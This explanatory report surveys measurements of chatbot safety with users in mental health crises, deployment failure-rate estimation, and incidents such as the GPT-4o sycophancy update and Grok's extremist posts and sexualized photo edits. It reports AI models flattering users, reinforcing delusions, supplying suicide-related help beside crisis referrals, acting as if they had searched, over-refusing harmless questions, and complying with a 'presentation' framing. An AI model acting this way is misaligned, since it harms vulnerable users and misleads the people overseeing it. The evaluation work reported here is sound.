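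Readers cannot reliably compare Astra's scores with those in the GPT-5.2 table because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test cases over time. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, so readers can safely compare only models in the same card.

### Help and harm in the same reply

Outside testers have found similar progress, but also a kind of failure that a simple check for warnings would miss. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published an audit of how chatbots treat people in a mental health crisis. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviors. The audit covered 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026).

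Transluce tried to make its simulated users realistic with anonymized patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic found by scanning real chats. The companies did not share the conversations themselves. Axios' *Study*, a news article about the audit, reports that recent models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes, stories about suicide and practical preparations for death, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

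Replies often urged the user to seek support and then supplied the harmful material anyway. The sympathetic shopping advice in the rope example fails in much the same way. These newer replies are an improvement, because older models were more likely to give the harmful content without expressing concern. Still, a grader that checks only whether a reply mentions a crisis line would pass many of them.

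Preference tuning may contribute to this pattern. Raters tend to reward sympathy and completed tasks, so a reply that offers both could score well unless they consider the task itself dangerous. The audit could not test this explanation because it examined finished models and did not change their training.

Mpathic, a company in Seattle, found a similar divide between obvious and subtle risk when it tested six major models with 300 role plays about suicide. Fifty licensed clinicians designed the role plays, each lasting 10 to 15 turns. The models usually handled explicit statements well and did worse with indirect ones, as Axios reported in *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. They did worse still on a separate test about eating disorders, where a user may present starvation as discipline or fitness. AI companies pay Mpathic to improve their models, so it is not fully independent,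 though it did publish these results, which are unflattering to the industry.

### Why long conversations are harder

A long conversation gives a model more chances to produce a harmful reply. If each reply had an independent 0.5% chance of being harmful, a 100-reply conversation would have a 39% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. Several studies from 2026 suggest that the risk per reply also tends to grow as the conversation continues, for at least two reasons. The model may lose track of its instructions, and its own earlier replies become part of the text it builds on.

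Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, isolated one part of the problem, recognizing that a person is suicidal. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards. They inserted 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. A statement could come at the start or after as many as 200 speaker turns. Forty-nine models and eight clinicians then judged whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts.

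The researchers scored the decisions with F1, here the harmonic mean of precision P (the share of flagged statements that really are suicidal) and recall R (the share of suicidal statements that get flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that catches 90% of the suicidal statements, but is right only 60% of the time when it flags one, scores 0.72.

Scores fell in every family of models as conversations got longer. Larger and newer models did better but also declined. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns, but eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored them at that point.

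The researchers then tested the 12 best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. Performance depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length, and it dropped most in transcripts designed to mislead the model. Repeating the instructions restored a median of 89% of the lost performance in the therapy transcripts, but only 38% in the misleading ones. So in the therapy transcripts, the models had mostly kept the ability to recognize suicidal statements, but the original instructions had lost some of their influence. A developer might recover much of the lost performance in such conversations by repeating the instructions, without retraining the model.

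However, labeling a statement is easier than answering a person. In Uppaal and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 could often identify the right kind of answer when asked but did not give it in ordinary use. Labeling statements well deep into a conversation is therefore necessary for a safe reply but does not ensure one.

#### Simulated users who push back

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety in mental health, points out that a fixed list of prompts becomes less useful once developers train on it, because a model can learn the test without improving elsewhere. One alternative is a multi-turn evaluation in which a second model plays the user and responds to what the chatbot writes.

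In their SIM-VAIL framework, Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each simulated user one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six intentions, such as seeking approval for a risky action or becoming dependent on the chatbot. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times against each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. They instructed the simulated user to stay in character while steering the chatbot toward a failure. A conversation ended after ten turns, or sooner if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. A grader then rated each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

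The failures often came from behavior that would be kind in another setting. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks whether something is contaminated. The chatbot reassures them, the relief makes them more likely to ask again, and the checking continues. A chatbot's enthusiasm for a manic user's plan that leaves no time for sleep can have a similar effect. These failures can happen without any single reply breaking a rule. The earlier version also reports that reducing one kind of risk can increase another.

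Ratings were worst for psychosis and mania, and they worsened as conversations went on. The study's design explains some of that trend, because the simulated user was trying to escalate and a conversation could stop as soon as the chatbot failed. A further experiment gives stronger evidence that earlier replies affect later ones. According to a summary from the University of Oxford, replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer. Within a single answer, too, a harmful opening makes a harmful continuation more likely.

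The chatbots' scores differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the lowest possible score, and the next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. The simulated user and the grader were both Claude models, so the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in those roles. Its score rose to 1.9 but remained the lowest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Grok 4 had the worst score of all.

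Other researchers also found Grok unusually permissive. An April 2026 study, described in IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*, found that Grok encouraged a simulated patient's suicide, while Claude and GPT-5.2 recognized the warning signs. Such large gaps between competing products suggest that much of the remaining harm depends on developers' choices and is not an unavoidable result of pretraining on web text.

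#### Replaying real conversations

Moore and colleagues tested models on conversations with real users rather than simulated ones. Eighteen people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, for example by feeding delusions, gave the researchers their transcripts. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, and showed each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages. They graded the model's reply for behaviors linked to delusions, then moved on to the user's next message. They never added the model's replies to the conversation, so the test measures how a model behaves after the original chatbot's mistakes, not whether it would have made them.

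Every model did better than the original chatbots on most kinds of behavior, and GPT-5.4 did much better. Its rate of delusional behavior was 15.6%, compared with 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. But newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a close relationship with the user, for example through romantic language, in 27.0% of the relevant replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

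More reasoning did not reliably help either. For GPT-5.4, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. A large Qwen model often excused the behavior in its reasoning by treating the conversation as fiction. In one case, its reasoning was that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the story.

To measure the effect of length, the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 more messages, failures to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Copying could explain part of this rise, because longer histories contain more bad replies to imitate. After the researchers adjusted for how often the behavior had already occurred, an extra 100 messages still raised delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and reduced attempts to discourage harm by about the same amount.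 The adjustment is statistical, so other differences between long and short histories could still contribute to these effects.

Eighteen people are too few to represent users in general, and some contributed far more material than others. The test also left out memory, a feature that lets a chatbot draw on past conversations, so Moore and colleagues think the rates they found may be lower than those in some real products.

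Developers have adopted similar methods. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, classifiers and settings for accounts that belong to teenagers or seem to. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer, and it ran the same prompts again after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000. These tests evaluated the whole product, unlike the Production Benchmarks.

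Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table, from Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those prompts included each kind of help.

| The reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
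| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The averages combine large rises and falls across subjects. Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which called for them. This resembles over-refusal and could teach teenagers to ignore the referrals. Questions that check on a user's safety nearly disappeared. Before the launch, almost every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question of some kind, but afterwards only 13% did.

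Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, largely because it missed many referrals. It did much better at withholding harmful content. It generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive dieting, and it refused every request for romantic or sexual role play. A year earlier, more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses to researchers posing as 13-year-olds had been harmful, Education Week (2025) reported. The two groups used different prompts and standards, so comparing their figures does not show how much ChatGPT improved.

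Some failures remained. When asked to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT declined and then began the scene in its next sentence. This reply broke OpenAI's rules for teenagers, which prohibit first-person violent role play even if it is not graphic.

Other failures were in the system that alerts parents rather than in the model's output, so more tuning of the model would not fix them. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

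The comparison before and after the launch is weaker evidence about the new settings than it appears, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds and released GPT-6 Astra during the second round. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed. It also did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

### Where developers and outsiders disagree

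OpenAI reported that its newest model improved on all six of its tests for teenagers, including self-harm, in the same season that Common Sense Media called the product unacceptable. Both could be right, because OpenAI's score falls when an answer violates its policy, while Common Sense Media's referral score falls when an answer leaves out a crisis resource. A reply that refuses to help a teenager hide an eating disorder and tells her to talk to her mother could pass OpenAI's test but fail Common Sense Media's.

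The results for GPT-5.4 show the same difference within one study. Moore and colleagues found that the model helped with self-harm or violence in less than 1% of the relevant replies, which fits OpenAI's high scores. But it actively discouraged harm in only 63.2% of the replies they checked for this. Developers and outsiders mostly agree that recent models seldom encourage suicide and that subtle or drawn-out cases remain difficult. They disagree more about how much a chatbot should do for a person in danger, which developers need to decide in their policies before they can tune for it.

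The choice of users also affects the results. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users were trying to cause failures, and Moore and colleagues' transcripts came from people whose conversations had gone badly, so neither set of conversations can be used to estimate how often ordinary ones go wrong. Stamatis and colleagues (2026), who studied safety tests for mental health, argue more generally that it is unknown how closely small simulated test sets match the way people really write. Stamatis has an interest in the question, as an employee of a company that makes a mental health chatbot, but the criticism applies to developers' tests as well. Ordinary use also includes people who deliberately try to get around a model's safeguards, and a model that treats vulnerable users well may still fail when someone does this.

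Even a realistic test records only what the chatbot wrote, so it cannot show whether a better reply would have changed what a person did next. Outsiders also usually can't tell which part of a product caused a failure. When ChatGPT stopped naming hotlines in its replies about depression, the cause could have been a newly tuned model, a prompt written to shorten replies, or a classifier that no longer detected the subject. OpenAI can test for the cause by switching off each part in turn, but Common Sense Media could see only the finished reply.

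## Measurements of deployed systems, and how developers trace a failure

A safety test measures how often a model fails on prompts that a tester chose. It doesn't measure how often people send such prompts, so nobody can calculate how many harmful answers a product gives from a test score alone. Only the company that holds the records of live use can use them to find both numbers.

### Failure rates and volume

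The expected number of harmful answers is a product of three quantities:

failures = N × P(sensitive) × P(failure | sensitive)

A conversation is sensitive if a harmful answer is a real possibility, and the model fails if it gives one. The number of failures is the total number of conversations, multiplied by the share that are sensitive and by the share of sensitive conversations in which the model fails. If people hold one million sensitive conversations and the model fails in 0.05% of them, it fails 500 times. A test of 1,000 similar conversations would have a 61% chance of finding no failures.

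Tuning can lower only the last of the three quantities, and growth in use can cancel the gain. If a developer halves the failure rate while the number of sensitive conversations triples, failures rise from 500 to 750. Even very low rates matter at the scale of a popular chatbot. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and so would give one harmful answer a day on average.

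### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behavior. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a large deployment will include more such queries than a small test.

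Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for large *n*

−log(−log Q(n)) = c + d · log n

where c and d are constants. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest values in a test and extend it to larger *n*. In practice, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

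Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 3 to 2, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. If it falls by the same proportion at each further tenfold step, it reaches about 1.33 for one query in 10,000 and 0.89 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of 4.6% and 13%. The developer would then expect about one query in 100,000 to produce the harmful answer at least 13% of the time.

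Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution instead of its extreme. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

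The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test, while real products handle billions of queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, but real users change what they ask. Such changes could matter a great deal, because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can alter the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

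Angell and colleagues also showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully under greedy decoding, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

### The October 2025 update to GPT-5

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often such conversations occur.

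| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

By these estimates, about 1,500 of every million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of messages in the same row also includes implicit signs. Some users belong to more than one group.

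OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially, because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when the events are this rare.

To improve the model, OpenAI wrote detailed guides that describe the signs of distress and the replies it does and does not want. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the model's answers or advised OpenAI. OpenAI then trained the model further and added test sets for mental health and emotional reliance to its Production Benchmarks.

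The next table shows live use and the hard tests separately. An inadequate reply is one that does not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines, a broader category than harmful replies. The third column is derived from the second.

| Subject | Fall in inadequate replies in live use | Score on hard tests, August 15 and October 3 versions | Fall in failures on hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% and 92% | 89% |
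| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 94% |

In two of the three subjects, failures fell further on the tests than in live use, which is unsurprising because the tests were built around an earlier model's weaknesses. The live figures are closer to what users experienced, but OpenAI does not give the failure rates behind them, so readers cannot calculate how many inadequate replies remained. A 65% reduction could be a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

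OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 replies. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than with GPT-4o. This comparison uses an older baseline than the August version of GPT-5, so it measures a different change. The experts agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their ratings, so what counts as a failure depends partly on who is judging.

The update made few other results visibly worse. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the two versions on 13 categories of difficult prompts, and scores improved in 12. The score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, which could be noise. The score for threatening harassment rose only from 65.3% to 70.6%. The rate of false answers on a test of factual questions rose slightly, from 49% to 52%.

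Tuning's share of the improvement in live use is less clear. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced in early September that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that testing of this routing had begun. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. The company attributes the fall in inadequate replies about self-harm to both the new model and these "additional safeguards". The hard tests compare two versions of the model, so they are better evidence that tuning helped.

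### Live failure rates beside hard tests

In June 2026, OpenAI published failure rates for its deployed models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5 through GPT-5.4. An automated grader checked the last reply in each conversation. The table compares GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 on five of the nine kinds of content that OpenAI also tests with hard prompts.

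| Content | Failures per 100,000 live replies (5.1) | Failures per 100,000 live replies (5.2) | Failures on hard prompts (5.1) | Failures on hard prompts (5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.0 | 88.7 | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.7 | 24.9 | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Harassment | 70.4 | 56.0 | 29.4% | 19.0% |
| Hate | 38.0 | 17.8 | 15.9% | 2.1% |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.0 | 7.2% | 4.7% |

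GPT-5.2 did better on all five sets of hard prompts, yet its failure rate in live use rose for sexual content and violent wrongdoing. That rate depends on both how often users raise a subject and how often the model then fails, so it can rise because more people ask, even if the tuning is no worse. The model may also have become worse at ordinary requests that the hard prompts don't represent.

To forecast live rates before a release, Williams and colleagues take recent conversations with the current model, remove its last reply, have the new model write another, and grade the result. Live rates later changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, missing only the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, while the hard prompts did so in seven.

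The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) are still rough. Across the 20 behaviors tracked in GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate than assuming that each behavior would be as common as in GPT-5.2. It underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. According to the paper, the method also cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A developer would still need stress tests or a method like that of Jones and colleagues for those.

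Williams and colleagues also found that failure rates often varied more over the weeks of a single model's release than between successive models. Changes in the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Whatever the cause, a comparison of live traffic before and after an update, such as the one from October 2025, can pick up changes unrelated to the update.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations

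*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Several of the researchers work for its maker, Slingshot AI. Ash's conversational model is trained to offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier can display a banner with the same information. The audit counted a failure when a user showed a risk of suicide or self-harm and received no crisis resources from either.

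An AI judge read every conversation four times and flagged 800 as possibly showing such a risk. The classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Clinical psychologists reviewed the other 344 and found a genuine risk in 80. The conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of those. The remaining three involved self-harm without suicidal intent, and in one of them the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message.

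Three failures amount to 0.015% of all the conversations, or 0.38% of those the judge flagged. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the flagged conversations, so the failure rate in risky conversations is 3 in 536, or 0.56%, assuming that the classifier was right about every conversation it caught. The true rate could be higher, since the psychologists did not review the 19,200 conversations that the judge had not flagged, so Stamatis and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound. All three failures came from the first 10,000 conversations. The absence of failures in the second 10,000 is weaker evidence, because the psychologists saw a conversation from that group only if the judge had flagged it in at least three of its four readings, instead of one.

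The researchers also ran four published test sets on Ash's conversational model, without the classifier, and on several GPT-5 models. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | Ash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to 30 questions about suicide | 11.3% | 60.2% |
| Harmful answers to prompts about suicide and self-harm | 0.4% | 29.0% |
| Harmful answers after the user adds "This is for a presentation" | 10.0% | 23.0% |
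| Unsafe answers to plainly dangerous requests about self-harm and eating disorders | 0.05% | 0% |
| Unsafe answers to repeated attempts to obtain suicide methods | 0.09% | 1.1% |

Stamatis and colleagues say that failures were far more common on some of these tests than in real use. That is probably true, but the failure rates measure different things. The tests checked whether the conversational model gave a direct or harmful answer, while the audit checked whether the whole system gave crisis resources. A reply with both a hotline number and dangerous advice could pass the audit.

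A direct answer can be appropriate. Clinicians had rated four of the 30 questions as very low risk, including one about which US state has the highest suicide rate. The GPT-5 models always answered these four directly. Ash did so only about 5% of the time, which would be over-refusal in a general assistant.

The audit found language that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had set up a code in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colors showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later sent only the symbols, the classifier used as a filter missed them, but the well-trained conversational model decoded them and gave crisis resources.

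### From a detected failure to a repair

OpenAI's documents support most of the expected steps in tracing a harmful answer, but they do not present them as one procedure, so the order below is partly an inference.

| Step | Evidence that OpenAI does this |
|---|---|
| Detect a possible failure | Documented |
| Have trained people review it in context | Documented, mainly for users who may have broken the rules |
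| Reproduce it | Inferred for individual harmful answers |
| Compare model versions | Documented |
| Compare results with and without a system prompt | Documented for a harmless quirk, inferred for harmful answers |
| Build a new test set | Documented |
| Change the prompt or retrain the model | Documented |
| Check that nothing else became worse | Documented |
| Monitor live use again | Documented |

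OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the first two steps. Automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, look for signs of harmful activity. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material and the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible threat to others.

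This process is designed mainly to judge users. A model can fail a user who has broken no rule, for example by answering the rope message with a list of shops. OpenAI says it also improves its models in response to observed use, but does not explain how a conversation gets from a reviewer to the people who train the model.

To reproduce a harmful answer, a developer would presumably rerun the same conversation many times. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each rerun will fail to appear in 100 reruns about 37% of the time, so a few safe replies would not show that the problem had gone away. The developer could then look for the cause by switching off parts of the product one at a time.

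The best-documented example of such a trace concerns a harmless habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins often. After GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's replies for verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. A few months later, the company found that the habit was concentrated in replies in a "Nerdy" style, which users could select and which had its own system prompt. That style accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many per reply as in all other replies.

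When OpenAI tracked the habit during training, it was growing at nearly the same relative rate with and without the prompt. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to favor answers that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI thinks the habit then spread when the company reused the model's answers as training examples.

OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data and retired the Nerdy style. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so for that model it added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Comparing replies with and without the Nerdy prompt had shown where the habit was strongest, but finding its origin required access to the training rewards. A harmful answer would often be harder to trace, because there may be no single word to count.

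OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the later steps for a more serious problem, in which warning signs are spread over a long conversation or several separate ones. OpenAI retrained the model to recognize these patterns and added "safety summaries", which are short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs that the model can consult. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI then checked ordinary conversations, where users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries didn't reduce general quality, though a preference test could easily miss a rare over-refusal.

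### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can carry out few of these steps because developers usually cannot share private user conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) of OpenAI tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. They had recent models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the resulting failure rates were within a factor of about three of the rates in live use.

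WildChat was much less accurate for failures involving tools and long tasks. It may also be a poor guide to conversations about delusions or suicide. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and people who know their words will become public may avoid sensitive subjects.

Researchers who study those subjects have had to simulate users, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did, or rely on a few volunteers, as Moore and colleagues did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses only 19 chat logs, which came from users who reported psychological harm or from their families.

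Developers' own figures have gaps too. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone with a painful secret may well choose a temporary chat, which these figures would miss.

Detectors can also make a failure rate look too low. Suppose that 800 users mention suicide openly and the model fails 1% of them, while another 200 only hint at it and the model fails 10%. The true failure rate is 2.8%, but a developer whose detector recognizes only the open statements will measure 1%. The developer could look for the missing cases by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but most of these would be private conversations that gave no cause for concern.

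## Incidents, repairs and lawsuits after release

Some harmful answers become public before the developer has found the cause, so it must explain and repair the failure under scrutiny. Between April 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI and xAI had to correct chatbots that people were already using, and Anthropic had to correct one shortly before its release. The companies traced some of the problems to training and others to a prompt, a product feature or a policy that allowed too much. Families and state governments that have sued OpenAI allege instead that its product decisions made ChatGPT permissive.

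### A flattering update to GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the new version praised almost any idea users proposed, and users reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged users to act on impulse.

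OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward flattery, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

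A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen without anyone intending to reward flattery. Let *w* be the weight of the primary signal:

r_total = w · r_primary + (1 − w) · r_feedback

Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If *w* is 0.8, the frank answer leads by 0.5. If *w* falls to 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. If the model starts out flattering half the time, perfect training at β = 0.5 would lower that share to 27% when *w* is 0.8 and raise it to 62% when *w* is 0.5.

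OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. One measure in such tests is the thumbs-up rating, which the update had also added to training. A model trained to earn approval would be expected to do well on a test that counts approval, so the A/B test could hardly have been an independent check.

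Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the test results were good, and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI's first repair took three days. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt to reduce flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems of personality or honesty block a launch even when the metrics look good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training and system prompts.

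Restoring the old model almost certainly removed whatever the update had added. But OpenAI published no measurement of flattery before and after the rollback, and the older version had the problem too. GPT-4o wrote most of the replies in Moore and colleagues' collection of delusional conversations, and the update is unlikely to explain that because it lasted only a few days.

Tuning caused this failure, and further training on the same mixture of rewards would probably have made the model even more flattering. OpenAI also made a mistake in launching the model, since the testers' doubts were a reason to wait.

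### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted replies that praised Hitler, and in some it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, temporarily disabled the bot's text replies and published an explanation on July 12.

According to xAI, an update to the software around the model had put old instructions back into Grok's prompt for about 16 hours. The instructions were to not be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. Reflecting the tone of an extremist post would make the reply extremist too. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experimentally removing parts of the instructions, the same one-change-at-a-time approach that developers use to trace other failures. It then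 deleted the lines and reworked the system.

xAI maintained that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The timing supports this, because an edited prompt takes effect at once and stops working as soon as someone deletes it. However, xAI did not publish the results of its experiments, so outsiders could not see how much each line contributed.

The prompt also doesn't fully explain Grok's output. None of its lines was an instruction to praise Hitler, and a model with stronger safety tuning should have kept to its limits while adopting a blunt tone. OpenAI, for example, ranks its rule against hateful content above anything in a customer's prompt and trains its models to respect that order. Musk said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". How readily a model complies depends largely on tuning, so the prompt seems to have exposed an existing weakness.

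Deleting the lines did not prevent a related failure a few days later. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier incident and sometimes answered with Hitler's name. xAI changed the prompt again. This time the harmful text came from search results, not from the old instructions or pretraining.

### Grok's edits of real people's photographs, January 2026

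In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to put them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, usually without the subject's consent, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

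In his first public response, Musk held users responsible, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 9, X restricted image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. This limited the number of people who could make such pictures but did not stop Grok from making them. On January 14, X announced that it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, and would block the creation of such images where they are illegal.

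By then, regulators had begun to act. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, and California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on January 26.

The restrictions only partly worked. After X announced them, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, often telling it that the person in the picture had not agreed. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round later that month. The two rounds used different prompts, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement. When the reporters sent similar prompts to OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots, all three declined.

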